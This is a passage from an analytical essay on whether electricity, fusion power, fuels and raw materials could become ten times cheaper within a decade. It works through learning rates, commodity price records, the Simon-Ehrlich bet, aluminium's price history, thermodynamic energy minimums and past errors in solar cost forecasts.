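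Even if the Korean figures are right, the fall in cost is far too slow to bring abundance soon. A cost that halves over more than thirty years falls by about 2% a year, and at that pace a tenfold drop would take over a century. World Nuclear News' *State support needed to make new Swiss reactors viable, report says* (2026) describes an assessment by ETH Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre. They concluded that new reactors in Switzerland would not be competitive under present conditions, and would need subsidies, protection from risk and much lower construction costs to make a profit.

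### Regulation or complexity?

Many people in the nuclear industry blame regulation, with some justification, and Amodei mentions it too. American safety rules multiplied in the 1970s and tightened again after Three Mile Island. Some builders had to tear out finished work and redo it to a new standard while interest accumulated on a plant that earned nothing. Countries where costs rose slowly or fell tended to have steadier rules.

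Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the rise in American nuclear construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the opposite of what an experience curve predicts. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

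Much of this seems to come from the difficulty of managing a very large building site, where crews wait for materials, for drawings or for another crew to finish. But regulation also adds to soft costs, because an inspector who wants more paperwork creates work for engineers and supervisors. The breakdown therefore shows where the money went more clearly than who was responsible.

Reactor costs rose in France despite stable rules, which suggests that regulation doesn't explain everything. Complex designs don't seem to make rising costs inevitable either, since South Korea avoided them. The two causes also compound each other, because complexity makes a change in the rules expensive and frequent changes stop builders from repeating the same design. A new rule may change only one part of a simple product, but in a reactor, a thicker pipe may need stronger supports, which may need a different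 floor, and engineers have to check all of them again. South Korea seems to have done well by keeping the same firms building similar reactors, often several on one site.

### Why solar panels got cheaper and reactors did not

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt (2020) offer a more general account in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*. They classify energy technologies by design complexity and the need for customization. Design complexity is roughly how many parts a product has and how strongly they depend on each other. The need for customization is how much the maker has to change the product for each site or customer. Solar modules are simple and identical almost everywhere, and their costs have fallen quickly. Wind turbines are more complex and need some adjustment to local winds and ground. Nuclear plants are extremely complex, and builders adapt each one to its site and to national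 rules.

The explanation is how quickly people can try something, see what went wrong and try again. A solar cell factory can change one production step and measure the result within days. A reactor builder with an idea for a better cooling system may wait ten years to see it run, by which time many of the engineers have moved on. If every site needs a different design, some of what the builders learn at one won't apply to the next.

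Unit size has a similar effect. A gigawatt of solar power takes about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. A new manufacturer would double its cumulative output 21 times in making them, while the builder of a one-gigawatt reactor would complete one unit. A mistake in an early panel also costs very little.

Researchers have compared these properties with measured learning rates. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) cites earlier work showing that greater complexity and more customization are both associated with lower rates. Katrin Sievert, Schmidt and Bjarne Steffen (2024) used the same approach to forecast the cost of direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. They expected it to cost several hundred dollars a tonne even at a scale of a billion tonnes a year, while many developers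 hoped for about $100.

Geothermal power, which uses underground heat, is a useful case because it involves neither nuclear fuel nor the fear of radiation. Mueller and colleagues listed all 514 geothermal plants brought into service over seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. The learning rate was −20%, so costs rose by 20% with each doubling of capacity. The uncertainty range is wide, from −41% to −3%, because the plants differ so much. Many early plants cost around $3 per watt in 2024 dollars, and several recent ones cost more than $10.

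They then interviewed 51 geothermal experts about the causes. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, which would raise later costs even if engineers were learning. But the experts also described the problems the typology predicts. Each reservoir has different rock and water, so each needs its own design. Projects involve many specialists who must work through several rounds together. Rules differ between places and keep changing. A new drilling crew can take two years to become fully effective. One interviewee said that developers learn very little from other projects unless those projects are next door.

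The results for individual countries fit that remark. The learning rate was +18% in the United States, close to zero in Kenya and Germany, and −53% in New Zealand. The same technology can get cheaper in one place and more expensive in another, as fission seems to have done. So we can't infer a technology's learning rate from its position in the typology alone. The typology is more useful for ruling out possibilities. Among the renewable and conventional power technologies that Mueller and colleagues reviewed, only solar had a learning rate clearly above zero in every study.

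There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Researchers rated the complexity of solar panels and reactors after learning which had become cheaper, which may have influenced their ratings. The same small group at ETH Zurich also did most of the work described here, so the studies are weaker evidence than the same number from separate groups would be. Direct air capture and fusion will be better tests because the forecasts were made before the costs were known.

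### How close is fusion?

Physicists usually judge progress in fusion by energy gain, which is the energy that comes out of the hot fuel, or plasma, divided by the energy put into it, but a power company cares about much more than that. World Nuclear News' *MIT develops framework for assessing economics of fusion* (2026) describes a new MIT method that considers the physical inputs needed to keep fusion going and the cost of building a plant that could compete in energy markets.

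Three approaches to fusion are in development. Magnetic confinement holds the plasma with powerful magnets, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement compresses a small pellet of fuel, usually with lasers. Magneto-inertial fusion combines magnetic fields with rapid compression, in machines that their designers hope will be smaller and simpler.

John Holdren, who trained as a plasma physicist and was President Obama's science adviser, assesses the first two in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026). In late 2023 the JET tokamak in England produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds, about a third of the power used to heat the plasma. But the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and the fusion power would have generated only about 7, so JET was a factor of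 70 short of breaking even on electricity.

Laser fusion has a better record on energy gain but a worse one on almost everything else. The best shot at the National Ignition Facility in California, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. An optimistic conversion would turn that into 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot used. The facility fires perhaps two shots a day, while a power plant would need about ten a second. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the 5 megajoules (1.4 kilowatt-hours) would be worth 14 cents, and Holdren recalls that the pellets cost around $10,000 each.

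Both experiments were built for research, not to generate electricity, so a commercial design would close part of these gaps. Other problems come from the reaction itself. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons, which weaken the surrounding metal and make it radioactive. Operators might have to replace parts often, in places where people can't safely work. Tritium is very rare in nature, so a plant would also have to make its own from lithium.

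Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reports that some 70% of fusion firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, but Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

### What fusion might cost

The common argument for cheap fusion is that the fuel is cheap and plentiful. Holdren replies that fission fuel already is, and that most of the cost of fission comes from building and maintaining the reactor. Estimates for fusion support his point. Under the assumptions that Böhnlein and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin use for the tenth magnetic fusion plant, fuel costs about 12 cents per megawatt-hour and the electricity costs about $115, so free fuel would save only about 0.1 per cent.

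Their study is the broadest collection of fusion cost projections so far. They gathered 590 data points from 56 sources published between 1975 and 2024 and converted them to 2018 dollars. For each type and stage of plant, they ran 10,000 simulations, each using a construction cost drawn from the range in the literature to calculate a levelized cost. The average levelized cost for the tenth plant of each type was $110 per megawatt-hour for inertial fusion, $115 for magnetic and $144 for magneto-inertial. The median for the first magnetic plant was $207.

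These figures are averages of expert projections, and nobody has yet built a plant to check them against. The magneto-inertial figure is especially weak because it is based on only two construction cost estimates.

Other projections cover a wider range. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes industry and investor reports that put the first commercial plants in the 2030s at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, and later ones at $60 to $100 if companies learn a great deal and build at scale. *The Economics of Fusion Energy* (Killeen, 2026), a master's project at Duke University, estimates a median of $313 for the first plant and $45 for a mature one. At $45, fusion would be competitive with large solar and wind farms but still several times too expensive for radical abundance, which would require about $10 if new electricity costs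 about $100 today and must fall to a tenth of that.

All these projections assume that plants get much cheaper as more are built, so they depend most on the learning rate. Böhnlein and colleagues calculated the rate that the literature implies. In their data, the average construction cost falls from $12,592 per kilowatt for the first magnetic plant to $6,086 for the tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so a drop that large requires a learning rate of almost 20% per doubling.

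They report average learning rates of 19.5% for magnetic fusion, 20.7% for magneto-inertial and 30% for inertial, so the "more than 30%" in their summary overstates their own results. The inertial rate also depends heavily on an assumption. They had no cost estimates for the first inertial plant, so they took the cost of the first magnetic one and added 30% because inertial technology is less mature. Without that addition, the implied learning rate would be about 24%.

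A rate of 20% would still be remarkably high for a machine of this kind. Historical estimates for fission range from 2 to 15%, depending on country and design, excluding cases where costs rose.

### A learning rate for a machine nobody has built

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Energy*, Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated a realistic learning rate for fusion from its characteristics. Their estimate was 2 to 8%, compared with the 8 to 20% common in earlier models, according to PulseAugur's *Fusion power cost declines may be slower than anticipated, study suggests*, a machine-written summary. The summary attributes the low rate to the size and complexity of fusion plants, two of the properties that seem to have held back fission.

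Böhnlein and colleagues instead credit Tang's team with finding that rates of 8 to 20% could be feasible. This is almost certainly a mix-up. In an article from the IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, Tang describes "a large discrepancy" between earlier assumptions and a sensible range. Böhnlein and colleagues themselves write that Tang's team found the assumed rates too high. They also cite Tang's work as evidence that their own 19.5% for magnetic fusion is too optimistic, which would make no sense if 8 to 20% were feasible, since 19.5% falls inside that range.

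The gap between the two ranges becomes very large after repeated doublings. The table applies different learning rates to the average cost of a first magnetic fusion plant, $12,592 per kilowatt.

| Learning rate | 10th plant, per kW | 100th plant | 1,000th plant | Plants needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (low end of Tang's range) | $11,800 | $11,000 | $10,300 | About 2 × 10³⁴ |
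| 8% (high end of Tang's range) | $9,500 | $7,200 | $5,500 | About 205 million |
| 15% (best historical rate for fission) | $7,300 | $4,300 | $2,500 | About 18,400 |
| 20% (implied by fusion projections) | $6,000 | $2,900 | $1,400 | About 1,280 |

The world has somewhat over 400 working fission reactors. At a learning rate of 8%, building more than twice that many fusion plants would cut the construction cost by a little over half. Killeen's sevenfold fall in the cost of electricity would take about 400 plants at a learning rate of 20%, and about ten million at 8%.

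Even if construction costs fell rapidly, a fusion plant would still cost money to run. For the tenth magnetic plant, Böhnlein and colleagues assume about $101 per kilowatt each year for fixed operation and maintenance, plus $15 per megawatt-hour that varies with output. A plant running 75% of the time produces 6.57 megawatt-hours a year per kilowatt of capacity, so the fixed part also comes to about $15 per megawatt-hour, for a total of about $30. On these assumptions, electricity would be three times too expensive for radical abundance even if the plant cost nothing to build. The $30 also leaves out waste, dismantling and replacement costs, which the researchers excluded partly to avoid speculation. If Holdren is right about damage from neutrons, the replacements could be expensive. Automation could lower the $30, and nobody knows how much maintenance a real plant will need.

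Cheaper loans would reduce the cost of fusion electricity more than cheaper fuel would. Reducing the discount rate from 7% to 5% or 3% lowers the projected cost by 19% to 38%, depending on the type of plant and the rate. But lenders charge higher interest on technologies that might not work, so the first plants are the least likely to get low rates.

### What the developers say

Fusion companies reject the ETH Zurich result, according to two replies that C3 Newsmag's *Zap Energy* relays from RealClearEnergy. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of the tokamak developer Commonwealth Fusion Systems, says the researchers have no affiliation with fusion and never spoke to any industry leaders. Anthony Pancotti, a co-founder of Helion, "absolutely" believes that fusion can be affordable and compete with other energy sources.

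Mumgaard's complaint would be stronger if he had named a specific error in the research. According to Böhnlein and colleagues, Tang's team did survey experts, though these may not have been the people who run fusion companies. Outsiders may miss a recent engineering advance, but insiders have money and careers at stake, and the forecasts that now look too optimistic came largely from people in the field. Böhnlein and colleagues are not neutral either. Three of them also work at the economic institute DIW Berlin, and one of the three, Alexander Wimmers, led an earlier report titled *Power Generation from Nuclear Fusion Not Expected in the Foreseeable Future* (cited in DIW Berlin, 2026). Still, readers can check the group's arithmetic, and most of it holds up.

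Pancotti's company, Helion, has a technical reason to expect a different result. C3 Newsmag describes the ETH Zurich findings as covering magnetic and laser fusion, the two main designs, while Helion is developing a pulsed system that does not need the fuel to ignite. If companies could make small fusion machines in a factory and ship identical copies, the typology would imply a higher learning rate. High-temperature superconductors, materials that allow stronger magnets in a smaller space, might also follow a steep experience curve. Industry reports in the review by Woodruff and colleagues base that argument on the record of similar advanced materials. The argument is fair for magnets, but a plant also needs buildings, turbines, a tritium system and somewhere to put radioactive parts.

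Woodruff and colleagues also give a reason to expect the first fusion plants to cost more than their designers think. The United States cancelled the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a magnetic fusion device, after its costs rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had approved. Later analyses found that planners had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make the unusual parts and check their quality.

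Fusion has to compete with other sources of electricity as well as become cheaper than it has been. Princeton Engineering's *Fusion's future in the U.S. could come down to dollars and cents* (2023) quotes the energy researcher Jesse Jenkins, who expects fusion plants to look much like fission plants to a grid operator and compete directly with them. If fission, long-lasting batteries or other clean sources do well, the highest construction cost at which fusion could reach 100 gigawatts in the United States, roughly the size of the country's present nuclear fleet, might fall by more than half.

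Timing is another obstacle for forecasts that rely on fusion for abundance in the 2030s. Suppose the companies are right, and the first commercial plant opens at the end of 2034 and sells electricity at $150 per megawatt-hour. To reach $10 by the end of 2039, the cost would have to fall by 42% a year, about as fast as the cost of hard disk drives has fallen. Böhnlein and colleagues assume that even a tenth plant takes six years to build, so a company that waited to see how its first plant performed before starting a second would not open the second until the end of 2040.

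## Why have fuels and raw materials not become much cheaper?

Miners and drillers have improved their methods for centuries, yet most fuels and raw materials cost about as much as they did long ago. In the American data that Farmer and Lafond use, the real price of coal stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-run trend. Coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond report much the same for oil and gas. Way and colleagues, using later data, also find that fossil fuel prices were close to their level 140 years earlier.

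### How flat is the record?

*Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015, revised 2019) has the broadest long record, covering prices and output for 65 metals, minerals and fuels from 1700 to 2018. World extraction grew more than 6,000-fold over that period, from 3.3 million tonnes a year to 21 billion. The paper's price index, which weights all 65 equally, shows large swings but no lasting rise or fall.

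Experience curves would have predicted much lower prices for fuels and raw materials. At a learning rate of 20%, prices would have fallen by 87% even if cumulative output had grown only 500-fold, which is about nine doublings.

Failing to find a trend in a single metal's price is limited evidence that none exists, because metal prices are erratic. If a price typically moves 20% a year in either direction and the changes last, a century of data can establish the trend only to within about 4 percentage points a year. A modest downward trend could therefore go undetected. But even at 4% a year, a tenfold fall would take 56 years.

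The economic historian David Jacks finds that commodity prices have risen slightly. His *From Boom to Bust* (2017) covers 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015, including crops and livestock as well as fuels and metals. A later update extends the record to 42 commodities and to 2023. The size of the rise depends heavily on the weight given to each commodity. The table compares the update with the larger figures from an earlier edition, reported in *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end* on the trade site Mining.com.

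| Weights | Change in real price since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of production in 1975 | +41% | +47% | +16% |
| Value of production in 2011 (earlier edition) | +252% | +192% | +46% |

The 2011 weights exaggerate the rise because commodities that have become more expensive have a higher value of production, and so receive more weight. Jacks prefers the 1975 weights for this reason. Equal weights have the opposite problem, since they count rye as much as petroleum, whose production was worth more than 500 times as much in 2011.

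Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from these choices. Schwerhoff and Stuermer count oil as one of 65 equally weighted commodities, while oil made up 24% of Jacks's sample by value in 1975. Jacks also mentions an earlier study that found prices falling by about 1% a year since the mid-nineteenth century, but it covered only metals and crops, not energy.

Grains and other crops such as cotton, sugar and coffee have fallen in real price since 1900, while oil, natural gas and precious metals have risen. Among other metals, aluminium, iron ore and lead have fallen steadily, but copper and nickel have risen since 1950. Way and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they write that constant prices are the rule for all minerals, though this is a fair description of the average.

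The long-run record supports Altman's bet that food will get cheaper within a decade, but the recent record is less favourable. Brian Potter, who writes about construction and manufacturing, examined more than a hundred commodities in an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *A commodity appears at first sight an extremely obvious, trivial thing* (2026). He found that almost all farm products got cheaper until around 2000, and that almost all have become more expensive since.

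None of these disagreements is large compared with what radical abundance requires. In the most pessimistic reading of the record, prices more than triple in a century, and in the more optimistic one they fall by 1% a year. For a tenfold fall in a decade, they would have to fall by 21% a year.

### Better machines and poorer ore

Way and colleagues call the usual explanation "running to stand still". Companies extract the richest and most accessible deposits first, so by the time their equipment has improved, they need it to reach deposits that are deeper, more remote or less concentrated.

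Copper mining has become much more efficient, but buyers don't see this in the price because the ore has become poorer. According to Schwerhoff and Stuermer, the average ore contained about 20% copper 5,000 years ago and contains less than 1% now. To produce a tonne of copper, a miner has to process five tonnes of ore at 20% copper, or 200 tonnes at 0.5%. If the price of copper is the same in both cases, the cost of digging, crushing and treating a tonne of ore must have fallen about fortyfold.

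Prices need not soar once the good ore runs out, because low-grade rock is so much more plentiful that it contains far more metal in total than rich deposits do. Schwerhoff and Stuermer build this pattern into their model. Each improvement in extraction is harder to achieve than the last but opens up more metal, so the cost of the new technology per tonne stays about the same.

The same pattern explains why reserves always seem about to run out. Reserves are only the deposits that companies can profitably extract with present technology. Copper reserves are about 0.8 billion tonnes, or 40 years of output at the present rate. The Earth's crust contains roughly two million times as much, and companies turn a little more of it into reserves whenever technology improves or prices rise. This may not continue forever. Some geologists suspect that below a certain concentration, metal atoms are locked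 inside other minerals and are much harder to extract, but the evidence on copper is inconclusive.

Better technology can also fail to lower a price because the price tends to follow costs at the most expensive mine needed to meet demand. If robots halve the cost of digging at the cheapest mine, its owner mostly earns more profit. The price falls only when costs drop at the most expensive mine still in use, or when cheaper mines expand enough to force it to close. Cartels can also keep prices high, as Schwerhoff and Stuermer suggest happened with oil after 1970.

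AI might upset the historical balance between progress and depletion. If AI helped miners improve much faster than their deposits got worse, prices would fall for a while. But lower prices would also encourage people to use more, which would send miners to poorer deposits sooner.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether metals would become scarcer. Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of resources, while Simon thought human ingenuity would keep them plentiful. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each on September 29, 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the real price of the basket had risen, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

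All five metals got cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon about $570, as Blackman recounts in *Wanna bet on that hypothesis?*, so the basket had lost about 57% of its real value, or about 8% a year. Even in the decade when Simon won his bet, metals got cheaper at less than half the rate needed for a tenfold fall over ten years.

The 1980s were also an unusually good decade for Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 periods, and the decade from 1980 was among his 15 worst. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59% of the time. In a shorter rerun by Paul Kedrosky, described in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon wins for eight of the ten start years in the 1980s but only four in the 1990s.

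These reruns show that Simon was lucky, but they are poor evidence that Ehrlich was right. The 98 periods overlap, so one long price boom can give Ehrlich a win in many of them. The data cover only ten separate decades, and Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon won five.

The terms of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. Suppose there is no trend, and each metal is equally likely to double or halve in price over ten years, independently of the others. If two double and three halve, Ehrlich's $1,000 basket is worth $1,100. He wins whenever at least two of the five double, which happens 81% of the time. Metal prices tend to move together, which makes his advantage smaller, but a 61% success rate doesn't require an upward trend. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a financial trade and finds that with a carefully chosen set of metals, Ehrlich should win more often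 than not.

Whether metals have become cheaper depends on the end date as much as the start date. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner 2025) finds that Simon would have won a bet that ran from 1900 to 1999. By 2024, after China's industrial boom and the invasion of Ukraine, copper and nickel were still cheaper than in 1900, but chromium and tin were not. Jacks finds that swings above and below the trend can last for decades. A forecaster who treats ten years of falling metal prices as the start of abundance may only be seeing prices fall back after a boom.

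### How many hours of work does it cost?

The best argument against this gloomy picture is that it measures prices without accounting for hourly pay, which has risen much faster. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy therefore use "time prices", the number of hours a person has to work to buy something. In *The Simon Abundance Index* (2018), they calculated that the real price of 50 basic commodities fell by 36% between 1980 and 2017, while the time price fell by 65%.

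An earlier study, *Trends in Real Prices of Representative Mineral Commodities, 1890-1957*, priced seven minerals in both hours of work and constant dollars. Most became cheaper on both measures, but their prices fell more sharply in hours of work.

Time prices are useful for assessing Musk's claim, which is about what people can afford, but less useful for judging whether mining or drilling has improved. Suppose the real price of copper never changes and real hourly pay grows by 2% a year. After 116 years, an hour's work will buy about ten times as much copper, even if nobody has found a cheaper way to produce it. All the gain comes from workers becoming more productive at other things.

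Pooley and Tupy's figures also start in 1980, the year of Simon's bet, when many commodities were expensive after the shocks of the 1970s. That helps to explain the 36% fall in real prices, which does not match the long record. The part of the fall in time prices that comes from rising incomes is more reliable. Real hourly income grew by about 80% over the 37 years, which would have reduced time prices by 44% even if real prices had stayed flat. Even the full 65% fall in time prices works out to only 2.8% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take about 80 years.

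Pooley and Tupy calculate time prices using average income per hour of work across the world. This choice matters more with AI, because if AI raised profits while wages stood still, average income would rise and time prices would fall, but someone living on wages could not buy any more than before.

### Cheaper light from fuel that isn't cheaper

People buy coal and electricity to get warm rooms, transport and light, and the cost of these services can fall steeply even when the fuel stays expensive.

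In a study published in 1996, William Nordhaus measured how far the price of light had fallen. He used a unit of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an ordinary household bulb gives off in an hour and a quarter. In 1800, a worker using candles had to work more than five hours to pay for that much light. In 1992, a worker using a compact fluorescent bulb had to work less than half a second. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) found that light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

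Light became cheaper mostly because light sources wasted less energy. A tallow candle gives less than 0.1 lumens per watt, since nearly all of its energy becomes heat. The compact fluorescent bulb in Nordhaus's data gives about 68, roughly 900 times as much light from the same energy. Electricity also became cheaper to generate. Farmer and Lafond note that coal power stations cost much less to build than they did at the start of the twentieth century, though coal itself did not get cheaper.

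A flat fuel price does not rule out abundance in what people use fuel for, which is a serious objection to judging abundance by the price of coal. But lighting improved so much because candles were so inefficient. Good LED bulbs now give 150 to 200 lumens per watt, and the physical limit for pleasant white light is roughly 300 to 350, so lighting can become perhaps twice as efficient again, but not 900 times. Large electric motors already turn more than 90% of their electricity into motion, and modern gas boilers waste little of their fuel. Heat pumps do better than boilers because they move heat from outside instead of making it, but typically only by a factor of three or four.

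Even lighting took a long time. A 3,000-fold fall over two centuries is about 4% a year, or tenfold every 58 years.

### Aluminium after 1886

At least one important metal did become radically cheaper within about a decade. Aluminium makes up around 8% of the Earth's crust, but it binds to oxygen so tightly that early chemists could extract it only with expensive sodium. Aluminium cost $12 a pound in 1880, according to the American Chemical Society's history of the industry.

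In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found a better way to make aluminum. They dissolved alumina, the metal's oxide, in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it, which separated the metal from the oxygen. New dynamos and hydroelectric plants supplied the current. In 1888 Carl Josef Bayer patented a cheap way to make alumina from bauxite, the main ore.

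| Period | Price per pound | Average yearly fall in real price |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 to 1900 | $4.86 to about $0.33 | 20% |
| 1900 to 1943 | About $0.33 to $0.15 | 3 to 4% |
| Since 1943 | $0.15 to about $1.13 | About 1% |

The last price in the table corresponds to a rounded $2,500 a tonne. It is higher than the wartime price in nominal dollars but lower in real terms, because prices in general have risen nearly twentyfold since then.

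The early fall in aluminium's price was about as fast as radical abundance requires. It slowed partly because manufacturers could replace sodium with electricity only once. After that they could build bigger and better cells, but they still had to pay for alumina, carbon and a great deal of power. Cumulative production also doubled quickly at first because the industry was tiny. World output was a few thousand tonnes in 1900, compared with more than 70 million now.

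Aluminium was expensive because the process for making it was bad, even though the element was plentiful. Other plentiful materials with bad processes might also collapse in price. Potter finds that commodities get cheaper when making them resembles manufacturing, with a repeatable process and a supply that is easy to expand. The largest fall he cites is for industrial diamonds, whose price dropped by 99.9% between 1900 and 2021 as factories learned to make them. Titanium may be a better candidate today. Its ores are common, but producers still make most of the metal in slow, costly batches, so a better process, perhaps one found with AI, could make it much cheaper.

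Gold and platinum are poor candidates for large price drops because they are rare. Steel and cement are poor candidates because, according to Potter, they have not become much cheaper even though they are made by factory-like processes. Much of steel's large price drop came in the nineteenth century, after the Bessemer process, so it does not appear in price data that start in 1900.

Industrial diamonds also show how unusual aluminium was. Their price fall was the largest Potter found, but it averaged less than 6% a year over 121 years.

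### How close are factories to the physical limits?

Making a metal from its ore takes energy because the ore is a stable compound. Iron ore is mostly iron and oxygen, and separating them takes at least as much energy as they would release by combining again. No designer, however intelligent, can avoid this minimum. For steel, removing the oxygen takes about 2 megawatt-hours per tonne, and heating and melting the iron takes about another 0.4.

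The table gives round engineering estimates for three materials.

| Material | Minimum energy, MWh per tonne | Typical practice | Energy's share of production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium from alumina | 6 | 14, nearly all electricity | 25 to 40% |
| Steel from iron ore | 2.4 | About 6, mostly coal | 20 to 40% |
| Cement clinker from limestone and clay | 0.5 | About 1, mostly fuel for the kiln | 30 to 40% |

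Clinker is the material that comes out of a cement kiln, before grinding. Factories in all three cases use only two to two and a half times the minimum energy, so they have far less room to improve than candle makers had. An aluminium smelter that used only the minimum would save 8 of the 14 megawatt-hours now used per tonne. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $400 a tonne, or 16% of a price of $2,500.

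The minimum energy needed to make a material depends on the chemical route, and a new route can have a lower or higher minimum. Today's aluminium smelters use carbon electrodes that burn away and supply some of the energy. Engineers have long wanted electrodes that don't burn, because smelting with them would release oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, but the minimum electricity would rise from about 6 megawatt-hours per tonne to about 9.

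Recycling metal avoids most of the chemistry of extracting it from ore, since scrap only has to be sorted and melted. Remelting aluminium takes about 5% of the energy of making it from ore. But there isn't enough scrap to meet growing demand, and dealers base scrap prices on the price of new metal. When new aluminium sells for $2,500 a tonne, clean scrap is also expensive, so most of the money saved on energy does not reach the buyer.

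### What if electricity became ten times cheaper?

Very cheap electricity could still make materials cheaper, because physical limits apply to the amount of energy needed to produce them, not to the price of that energy. Suppose the price of industrial electricity falls from $50 to $5 per megawatt-hour, producers pass on the whole saving, and nothing else changes.

Few materials depend more on electricity than aluminium, which takes 14 megawatt-hours per tonne to make. If the price of electricity fell tenfold, from $50 to $5 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for each tonne would cost $70 instead of $700. The price of the metal would fall from $2,500 to $1,870, or by only 25%.

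The effect on steel is much smaller. An electric furnace that melts scrap uses about 0.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. Cutting its electricity bill from $25 to $2.50 per tonne would lower a steel price of $700 per tonne by about 3%. Steelworks that start from ore would save even less at first, because they run mainly on coal and make much of their own electricity from waste gases.

Over time, steelmakers could switch from coal to hydrogen made with electricity to strip the oxygen from iron ore. The hydrogen process takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of steel in all, which costs $175 at $50 per megawatt-hour. A traditional steelworks uses about 0.8 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel, which costs around $160 at $200 per tonne of coal, so there is little reason to switch on cost alone. If electricity fell to $5 per megawatt-hour, the hydrogen process would need less than $18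 of electricity per tonne of steel, and switching would save about $140, or 20% of the price of steel. The steelmaker would have to pay for new furnaces and electrolysers out of that saving.

Aluminium's price would have to fall to $250 a tonne to meet the threshold for radical abundance. A smelter needs about 1.9 tonnes of alumina for each tonne of metal. At $400 a tonne, the alumina alone costs $760, about three times the target, before the smelter pays for electricity, carbon or labour.

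## How accurate have past cost forecasts been?

Most official forecasts put the cost of electricity far above $5 per megawatt-hour, but official forecasts of energy costs have often been wrong. Solar power got cheaper much faster than modellers expected, and American reactors cost about three times what utilities expected. A reader who wants to correct the abundance forecasts for similar errors has to know whether those forecasts are likely to be too high or too low.

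### The solar projections

Governments plan climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

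For a solar power system that cost $100 in 2010, the average projection implies a cost of about $77 in 2020, and even the steepest projected decline implies more than $54. The actual cost was about $20, a fall of about 15% a year, and none of the models had come close to predicting it. Costs fell nearly as fast over that decade as the 16% a year that a tenfold drop in electricity costs by the end of 2039 would require. But the 15% covers only the cost of building the systems and excludes storage.

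Modellers call these numbers projections because each one shows what would follow from a particular set of policies, whether or not those policies are likely. That is a fair defence of average projections that were too high, but a weak one for scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Way and colleagues found that the solar electricity costs in those scenarios, including ones from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, were also consistently too high. A forecast published in 2010 that just extended the experience curve came much closer to the actual cost in 2020.

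The IEA and the modelling teams did better on fossil fuels. A forecaster who assumes the future will look like the present will usually do well with coal, whose price has no long-run trend, and badly with solar panels.

Many projections still seem too pessimistic about costs, especially for solar power and batteries. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) report this in *Clean technology cost projections*, which compiles more than 33,000 figures from 114 studies, including the IEA's yearly outlooks from 2000 to 2024. They base that judgement on other recent research, since nobody can yet check a projection for 2050. They also removed figures that were far from the average without an obvious reason, so their collection may understate how much forecasters disagree.

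### Costs that fell through the floor

Many of the models already include experience curves, but modellers restrict them with floor costs, below which a technology's modelled cost cannot fall. They do this partly for technical reasons. A typical model calculates the cheapest mix of technologies over many decades, with all future costs known in advance. With a steep experience curve, the model would build huge amounts of solar power immediately, far faster than any real industry could, to make later solar power cheap. Floor costs and limits on the speed of construction prevent this.

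Modellers had little evidence about where to set these limits, and each limit makes solar power look more expensive. Way and colleagues compared floor costs published between 1997 and 2020 with actual costs and found that solar systems had repeatedly become cheaper than the supposed minimum. They know of no evidence for floor costs and leave them out of their own forecasts.

Some minimums are much firmer than others. Chemistry sets the minimum energy for smelting aluminium, and experience cannot lower it. The minimum costs for wind power and for running a fusion plant are more like the supposed minimums that solar power's costs fell below, because a new way of working could lower them.

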